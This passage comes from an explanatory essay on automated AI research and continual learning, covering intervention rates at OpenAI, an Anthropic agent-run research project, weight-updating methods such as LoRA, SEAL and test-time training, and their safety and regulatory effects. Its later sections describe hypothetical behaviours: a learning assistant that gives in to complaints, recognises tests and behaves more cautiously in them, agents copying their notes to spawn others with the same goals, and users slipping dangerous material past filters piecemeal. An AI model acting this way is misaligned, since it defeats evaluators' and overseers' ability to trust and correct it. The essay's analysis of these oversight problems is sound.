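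The staff's own estimates fit this picture. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Suppose a share $p$ of the research process becomes 12 times as fast and the rest stays as it was. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/12},$$

which equals 2 when $p$ is about 0.55. So a twelvefold gain on a little over half of the process would be enough to double the pace, and even an unlimited gain on that share would raise it only to about 2.2 times. This is an illustration, since people tend to overestimate such gains, and waiting for computers may take up as much of the unchanged part as human judgement does. Anthropic has already met one such limit, in that its people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

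### How often people step in at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

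By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. An AI classifier sorted the agents' tasks by outcome and by how long a person would have needed to do them. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote. This may be because the agents plan badly, or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

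One of OpenAI's observations seems to count against Patel's argument. Employees report that agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. An outsider would know very little about this infrastructure, so troubleshooting it seems to require experience at the company. The agents may be reading code and documentation quickly enough to make up for the missing experience, or OpenAI may have trained them on internal material. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that some of the knowledge people gain on the job is available in writing.

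Naam reads OpenAI's figures much less favourably. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without intervention only 86 percent of the time. He estimates that they succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that their success rate in July was no better than over the seven months as a whole. Autonomous research would require completing many such tasks in a row. If an eight-hour project consisted of 32 of them, and any failure ended the project, the chance of finishing it without intervention would be $0.86^{32}$, or less than 1 percent. Agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the real chance is higher, but how much higher depends on the kind of mistake.

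In November Naam repeated the exercise with newer data from OpenAI and a first set from Google. The length of task that AI completed with 80 percent success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected.

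Part of this gap may reflect learning on the job. METR times its benchmark tasks with generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might work up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume people who know the project, a tenfold difference would leave only a three- to fourfold gap to explain. The experts' advantage comes from experience that the frozen model doesn't have, so the tenfold difference would quantify Patel's first premise. Slow growth in the figure could also have other causes. Researchers may hand over messier tasks as models improve, and OpenAI reports that they now delegate more complex work.

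### Open-ended projects

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents based on Claude ran a research project from start to finish. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. Write $F$ for the score of the weak supervisor alone, $C$ for the score of the strong model when it trains on correct answers, and $S$ for its score under the method being tested. The measure of success was the share of the gap that the method closes,

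$$\frac{S-F}{C-F}.$$

Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between $F$ and $C$ in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. If $F$ were 60 and $C$ were 80, for example, the humans' score would be 64.6 and the agents' would be 79.4.

The comparison is uneven, because two people working ordinary weeks would have put in only about 80 hours. But the frozen models designed every experiment themselves and used findings from one to design the next. So a shared record was enough for them to make a lot of progress within a single project that had a reliable score.

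Anthropic also reports that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A lack of learning doesn't seem to explain the poor transfer. More experience with the same small models would probably have taught the agents more about those models, and human researchers' methods often fail at larger scale too. Choosing the problem may well depend on experience, but the experiment didn't test whether the agents could have chosen it themselves.

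Without a reliable score, a failure would be harder to interpret. Suppose agents work on the question that an unpublished paper addresses, do all the engineering, and produce a result that the paper's authors reject. The authors would know from their own work on the question what a convincing answer needs, so an expert new to the question might satisfy them no better than the agents did.

### Missing learning or something else?

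Comparing a model with a newcomer like that expert can help tell the two kinds of failure apart. If a skilled person can do a task on their first day and a frozen model can't, the model's problem isn't a lack of experience on the job. Greenblatt used a version of this argument in 2025, when models did worse at autonomous software engineering than people who had three hours for the task. He attributed this to the models being bad agents or confused, and he suspected the same was true of most useful tasks.

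Later progress supports his view on software. METR measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. By this measure, which Anthropic cites, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 12 hours two years later. Neither model changed its weights in use, so the older model's limits on such tasks must have come mostly from something other than an inability to learn. But METR's tasks are largely self-contained, and a newcomer can do them too. They don't measure how a frozen model would do in the sixth month of a project, when an experienced colleague has the greatest advantage.

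OpenAI's record of interventions could help with this. A newly hired expert might need the same correction as an agent the first time, but an agent that needs it again the following week has failed to learn in the way Patel describes. OpenAI's published figures count the tasks in which people intervened, but don't separate first corrections from repeated ones.

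## What learning in use would change about speed and oversight

If agents kept every correction, nobody would have to make the same one twice. Recursive self-improvement may not need this ability but could go faster with it. Several groups have built models whose weights change in use, though most of these models are small. The law professor Wilf-Townsend noted in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The coding-assistant company Cursor came closest, with a specialised model that it updated several times a day. No laboratory seems to have released such a general-purpose model since. Fan, He and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), still described the ordinary language model as trained once and then frozen.

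### How models learn while in use

Some methods leave the original weights alone and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In the most common kind, LoRA, a weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$, the adapter holds about 66,000, or 0.4 percent as many. An operator can save it as a file and remove it without harming the model.

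In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it. Software trains an adapter on the passage and the list, then tests the model with questions about the passage without showing it the text. If a list leads to better answers, further training makes the model more likely to write lists like it.

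Zweiger and colleagues' model had 7 billion weights and at first answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5 percent, and adding the model's own lists raised it to 39.7 percent. After two rounds of learning to write better lists, it reached 47.0 percent, slightly more than it did with lists from the much larger GPT-4.1. On a second task, a model with 1 billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5 percent of the time, up from 20 percent before it had practised choosing. But the researchers had picked puzzles that this model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings designed by people.

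SEAL has a recursive element because the model gets better at producing the material it learns from, but the gains shrank after the second round. Testing one list took 30 to 45 seconds, so testing a round of 250 lists one after another would take two to three hours. As the model learned new passages, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, avoided separate training for each document. They built a second network that reads a document and writes the adapter for it in under a second. To train this network, they compared two versions of the same frozen model, one with the document $c$ in its context window and one with the adapter $H(c)$ but no document. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, training reduces

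$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta+H(c)}(y \mid x)\big),$$

which measures how far the second version's answers differ from the first's. With a base model of 2 billion weights, the version with the adapter scored 82.5 percent as high on a reading test as the version that could see the document.

This training target also limits what the method can teach. The adapter learns to imitate a frozen model that has the document in its context window, so even a perfect adapter would do only about as well as that model. If Byrnes is right that a frozen model can't understand linear algebra from a textbook in its context window, the adapter would store the textbook's contents without adding the understanding that the frozen model lacks.

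*Internalizer* (2026) applies the same idea to a far larger model, with 284 billion weights, and to documents of up to 4,096 tokens. With the adapter and no document in view, the model predicted 84.9 percent of the document's tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This was a recitation test in which the model received the correct preceding text at every step. Nobody has yet measured what these adapters add in real work. *vSFT* (2026) uses a network of this kind to update an agent's weights from a supervisor's comments.

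Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a model go on training on whatever it is reading. After each batch of about 1,000 tokens, software changes some of its weights by the rule

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1}),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the average error in predicting that batch and $\eta$ is the step size. Only parts of the last quarter of the layers change, and fixed weights beside them protect what the model already knew. During the original training, Tandon and colleagues looked for starting weights that would work well after such updates, whereas ordinary training looks for weights that work well as they are.

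Their model, which had 3 billion weights, predicted texts of 128,000 tokens slightly better than a model that attends to the whole text, and was 2.7 times as fast. But it retrieved a passkey hidden in a text of that length only 6 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the full-attention model. The updates seem to preserve the gist of a text and lose its details. Each new text starts from the same weights, so the learning lasts only if an operator saves the changed ones. The method is the sort of explicit weight-updating algorithm that Byrnes thinks real learning requires. However, it makes only 128 updates over a text of 128,000 tokens, while his Atari program needed about a million.

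*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a network called Hope, whose parts change at different rates. Fast parts take in new information, and slower ones can gradually absorb what is worth keeping. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a version of this design learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Ordinary in-context learning lost the first language after learning the second, while a version with three rates of change kept nearly all of it. The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, and another experiment fitted part of the design into an existing model with 8 billion. Since almost all the weights can change in every session, the full design would be expensive to run for many users. It also still forgets, which *Nested Learning* treats as a natural consequence of compressing experience into a network of limited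 size.

Fan and colleagues' self-editing model changed itself without any training, but the method is fragile. In five of the eight sessions behind its best results, the model withdrew its edit. A smaller model from the same family, with 9 billion weights, reduced its own accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero by editing itself. Some of the larger model's gain also came from getting stuck in repetition less often, which has little to do with mathematical skill. Before the edits, it sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times.

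### How growth could speed up

Learning in use could remove the wait for a successor. *Recursive Criticality* gives the limit on growth as $(\ln \mathcal{R})/\tau$, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the feedback and $\tau$ is the length of a cycle. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.2 and $\tau$ is 100 days, gains take at least 380 days to double. If updates arrived every ten days and passed gains on equally well, the minimum would fall to 38 days. But frequent small updates may lose more of the gains than a full training run does. If the losses lowered $\mathcal{R}$ to 0.9, each cycle would gain less than the one before, and faster updates would make the process die out sooner.

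Learning in use would also let many copies of a model collect experience at once. Patel expects this to be the main source of progress once AI reaches human level, and calls it a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In a version suggested to him by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, agents do different jobs and bring what they learn back to a central model, which trains on it in batches. If 10,000 copies worked eight hours a day, they would collect 80,000 hours of experience daily, or about 40 years of full-time human work. Much of it would overlap, since copies that run into the same bug would learn the same thing.

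In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed give a more general reason for learning from experience. According to their "big world hypothesis", the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation, so the agent has to keep adjusting to whatever part of the world it is in. They argue that artificial training data can't replace this learning, because the data comes from a much simpler world and people have to judge which of it is good. Sutton would copy a trained agent and let the copies keep learning, instead of paying to retrain on internet data.

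This is a better argument for robots and office work than for AI research, where an experiment can often show whether a model's ideas about training are wrong. Millidge's version also doesn't need copies that learn. Frozen copies could save records of their work for the central model to train on every week, and the successor claim allows such frequent retraining. And a million copies doing bookkeeping would get better at bookkeeping and earn money for chips, but they would discover little about how to build a better model.

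How much learning in use speeds up recursive self-improvement depends on how deep the learning goes. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly joins online debates about AI forecasting, distinguishes weak from strong forms of continual learning. Weak forms extend the context without limit but don't give the model deep skills. Strong forms would update all the weights during use and produce insights as deep as those from reinforcement learning, without ruining the model's other abilities. Nesov thinks strong forms would probably be enough for systems to redesign their own architectures, and so the way they learn. He also warns that weak forms, which look harmless, might gradually develop into strong ones.

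By this standard, Tandon's and Charakorn's methods are weak forms of learning in use, since both replace a long context. TTT-Discover goes deeper, but only on a single problem. Nobody seems to have shown a strong form working in a large model.

Byrnes makes a related argument in his review of the debate about a "sharp left turn", AI safety researcher Nate Soares's term for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while its training in safe behaviour fails to keep up. Byrnes argues that autonomous learning is what makes open-ended progress possible. People developed science and technology without training data from a more advanced civilisation, by trying out ideas and building on the ones that worked. A system that learned this way could keep improving after its developers had nothing left to teach it.

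Human history shows that open-ended progress needs a way to accumulate ideas, but not that a model's weights must change during use. A series of frozen models can also accumulate ideas if each model passes them to its successor. Learning in use would therefore speed up progress but not be necessary for it, unless Byrnes is right that such a series couldn't master new concepts without people.

### Why the change may be gradual

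Apart from forgetting, the main technical difficulty is combining what many copies have learned. Suppose two copies of the earlier two-weight network, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, both start with weights of zero. One learns to output 2 for the inputs 1 and 1 and ends with the weights (1, 1). The other learns to output 3 for the inputs 1 and 0 and ends with (3, 0). Averaging the weights gives (2, 0.5), which outputs 2.5 and 2 instead of the correct 2 and 3. Adding the changes gives (4, 1), which does worse, with outputs of 5 and 4.

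Training one network on both examples avoids the problem, so it is safer to pool the copies' experience than their weights. But this takes a central training run, which brings back some of the delay. Joint training also causes some interference. When Zweiger and colleagues trained their model on 200 passages together, it answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 47.0 percent when it learned each passage separately.

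Giving each user separate weights would also make cloud services more expensive. These services are cheap partly because many users share one set of weights, which a chip can read once and apply to a whole batch of requests. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes, so a million personal copies would need 54,000 terabytes. Adapters 0.4 percent as large would need only 216 terabytes. After a short period of training, adapters usually work almost as well as full updates, but they may be too small to hold months of experience.

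*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that continual learning will first be applied where many users can share one update, or where a company will pay for a model that has learned its codebase and internal documents. The cost of separate updates matters much less for recursive self-improvement, because an AI company could run thousands of research agents on one set of weights and update them all together.

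Patel expects gradual progress because in-context learning was already impressive in GPT-3 and developers are still improving it years later. In December 2025 he predicted that in 2026 some laboratory would probably release something it called continual learning. Rivals would then use the product to work out how it was made, copy it and improve it slightly. He adds that earlier supposed advantages, such as user data, have not stopped the leading companies from overtaking one another every month or so.

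If Patel is right, no company will get far ahead by being first. But quick imitation doesn't slow the field as a whole and may speed it up, because every laboratory soon uses the best method any of them has found.

### The case for a sudden jump

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives the argument for faster change. An overhang here is unused potential that one missing piece could release. Language models already contain more knowledge than any person has, and they learn quickly from what is in the context window, but this learning is not carried over into the weights. Like Byrnes, the post suggests that really new concepts may require changes to the weights. If somebody found a reliable way to make these changes, models might improve abruptly, because everything else they need is already in place.

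The post treats reinforcement learning, which taught existing models to reason at length, as a precedent for learning in use. The length of tasks that models can complete went from doubling every seven months to doubling every four or five, and many people credit reinforcement learning with the speedup. Learning in use might have a similar effect on projects that last for weeks, where agents now lose information each time the scaffold condenses their work.

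Current experiments show little sign of such a jump. Storing a document in the weights with Doc-to-LoRA generally works less well than leaving it in the context window, and Tandon and colleagues' model loses exact details. Scaffolds have also already used up part of the overhang. An agent with good notes carries some information between sessions, so better memory would help it less than it would help a model with none.

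One commenter on the post thinks suitable training data is scarce. Models train mostly on finished documents, which seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and doing better the next time. An existing architecture might therefore be able to learn during use if it were trained on such examples. If so, the small gains so far are weak evidence against an overhang, since a developer with the right data might get a large improvement from a known design.

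### Safety tests that go out of date

Before a release, developers and government institutes test whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether it refuses harmful requests. These tests remain useful after release because users get the same weights the testers had. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for making models behave as intended also assume a single, static model.

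Even with frozen weights, tests can miss much of what a system will later be able to do. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled a frozen model's success rate by changing only its scaffold, so a test with the first scaffold would have missed more than half of what the system could eventually do. Stored memories cause a similar problem, according to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post from June 2026. Testers can put a new model through thousands of artificial situations, but they can't easily recreate an agent's memory after months of real work, because each entry depends on earlier events. They could construct an artificial memory at some expense, or keep testing agents while people use them.

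If the weights change too, earlier test results may no longer apply to the model. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot that learns from its users' reactions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users complain when it refuses a request. Suppose 95 out of 100 of them have honest purposes. A model that learns to satisfy users will learn to give in when they complain, including to the other five. CodeBot might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them.

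CodeBot is hypothetical, but further training does weaken safety behaviour in experiments. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) traces more of this damage to training examples with large gradients, which change the weights most. Filtering out these examples preserved more of the safety training, and the models still learned their tasks about as well. It is less clear that filtering would suit a research agent, because its most surprising results may be the ones with large gradients.

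An operator can delete a harmful note much more easily than a harmful lesson in the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* therefore considers unlimited, unreadable updates much more dangerous than limited ones in plain text. But an agent that keeps everything it has learned in ordinary text files could copy them and start other agents with the same goals, without having to steal any weights.

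Developers leave dangerous material out of the training text as a precaution. Learning in use would weaken this precaution because a model could learn the material later. A malicious user could supply it one harmless-looking piece at a time, which is harder for a filter to catch than a complete set of documents.

### Rules for a model that keeps changing

Some laws, including provisions of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Wilf-Townsend argues that such thresholds become less reliable if a model can gain abilities after its original training. If each user's copy develops differently, there will be at least as many models as users, and an audit of the original will reveal little about any of the copies.

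Learning in use also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, and a software company then adapts the model for the insurance business. An insurance agent uses it for a long time and unintentionally makes it discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but is the person least able to foresee or test for it. Some lawyers would rather regulate AI companies' conduct than individual models, but this too works less well if important changes happen after a model has left the company's control.

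Oxford Martin AIGI suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that testers examined, and testing it again if it drifts further. Developers could also log what it learns, and keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that change. But a drift limit needs a good measure of drift, and counting changed weights isn't enough, because changing very few can greatly alter what a model can do. The Rio Times describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 percent of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in their model with noise, after which it could solve almost nothing.

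A limit based on test results would be better, but it would cover only what the tests measure, and a model that learns from its tests may simply get better at passing them. Oxford Martin AIGI hopes that researchers will learn to check inside the network whether the mechanisms behind its refusals have survived each update. Researchers don't yet have mature methods for following these mechanisms as a model learns. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuously monitoring individual copies could also intrude on users' privacy.

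A recursively self-improving system that does AI research inside a company may never be released to the public, so rules that take effect at release would not apply to it, however much it learned. Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every model that has modified itself, which would cover internal systems too. But if a full set of tests takes a week and the weights change every night, the company must either use six out of every seven versions untested or delay the updates. Delaying them would bring back much of the wait that learning in use was meant to remove.
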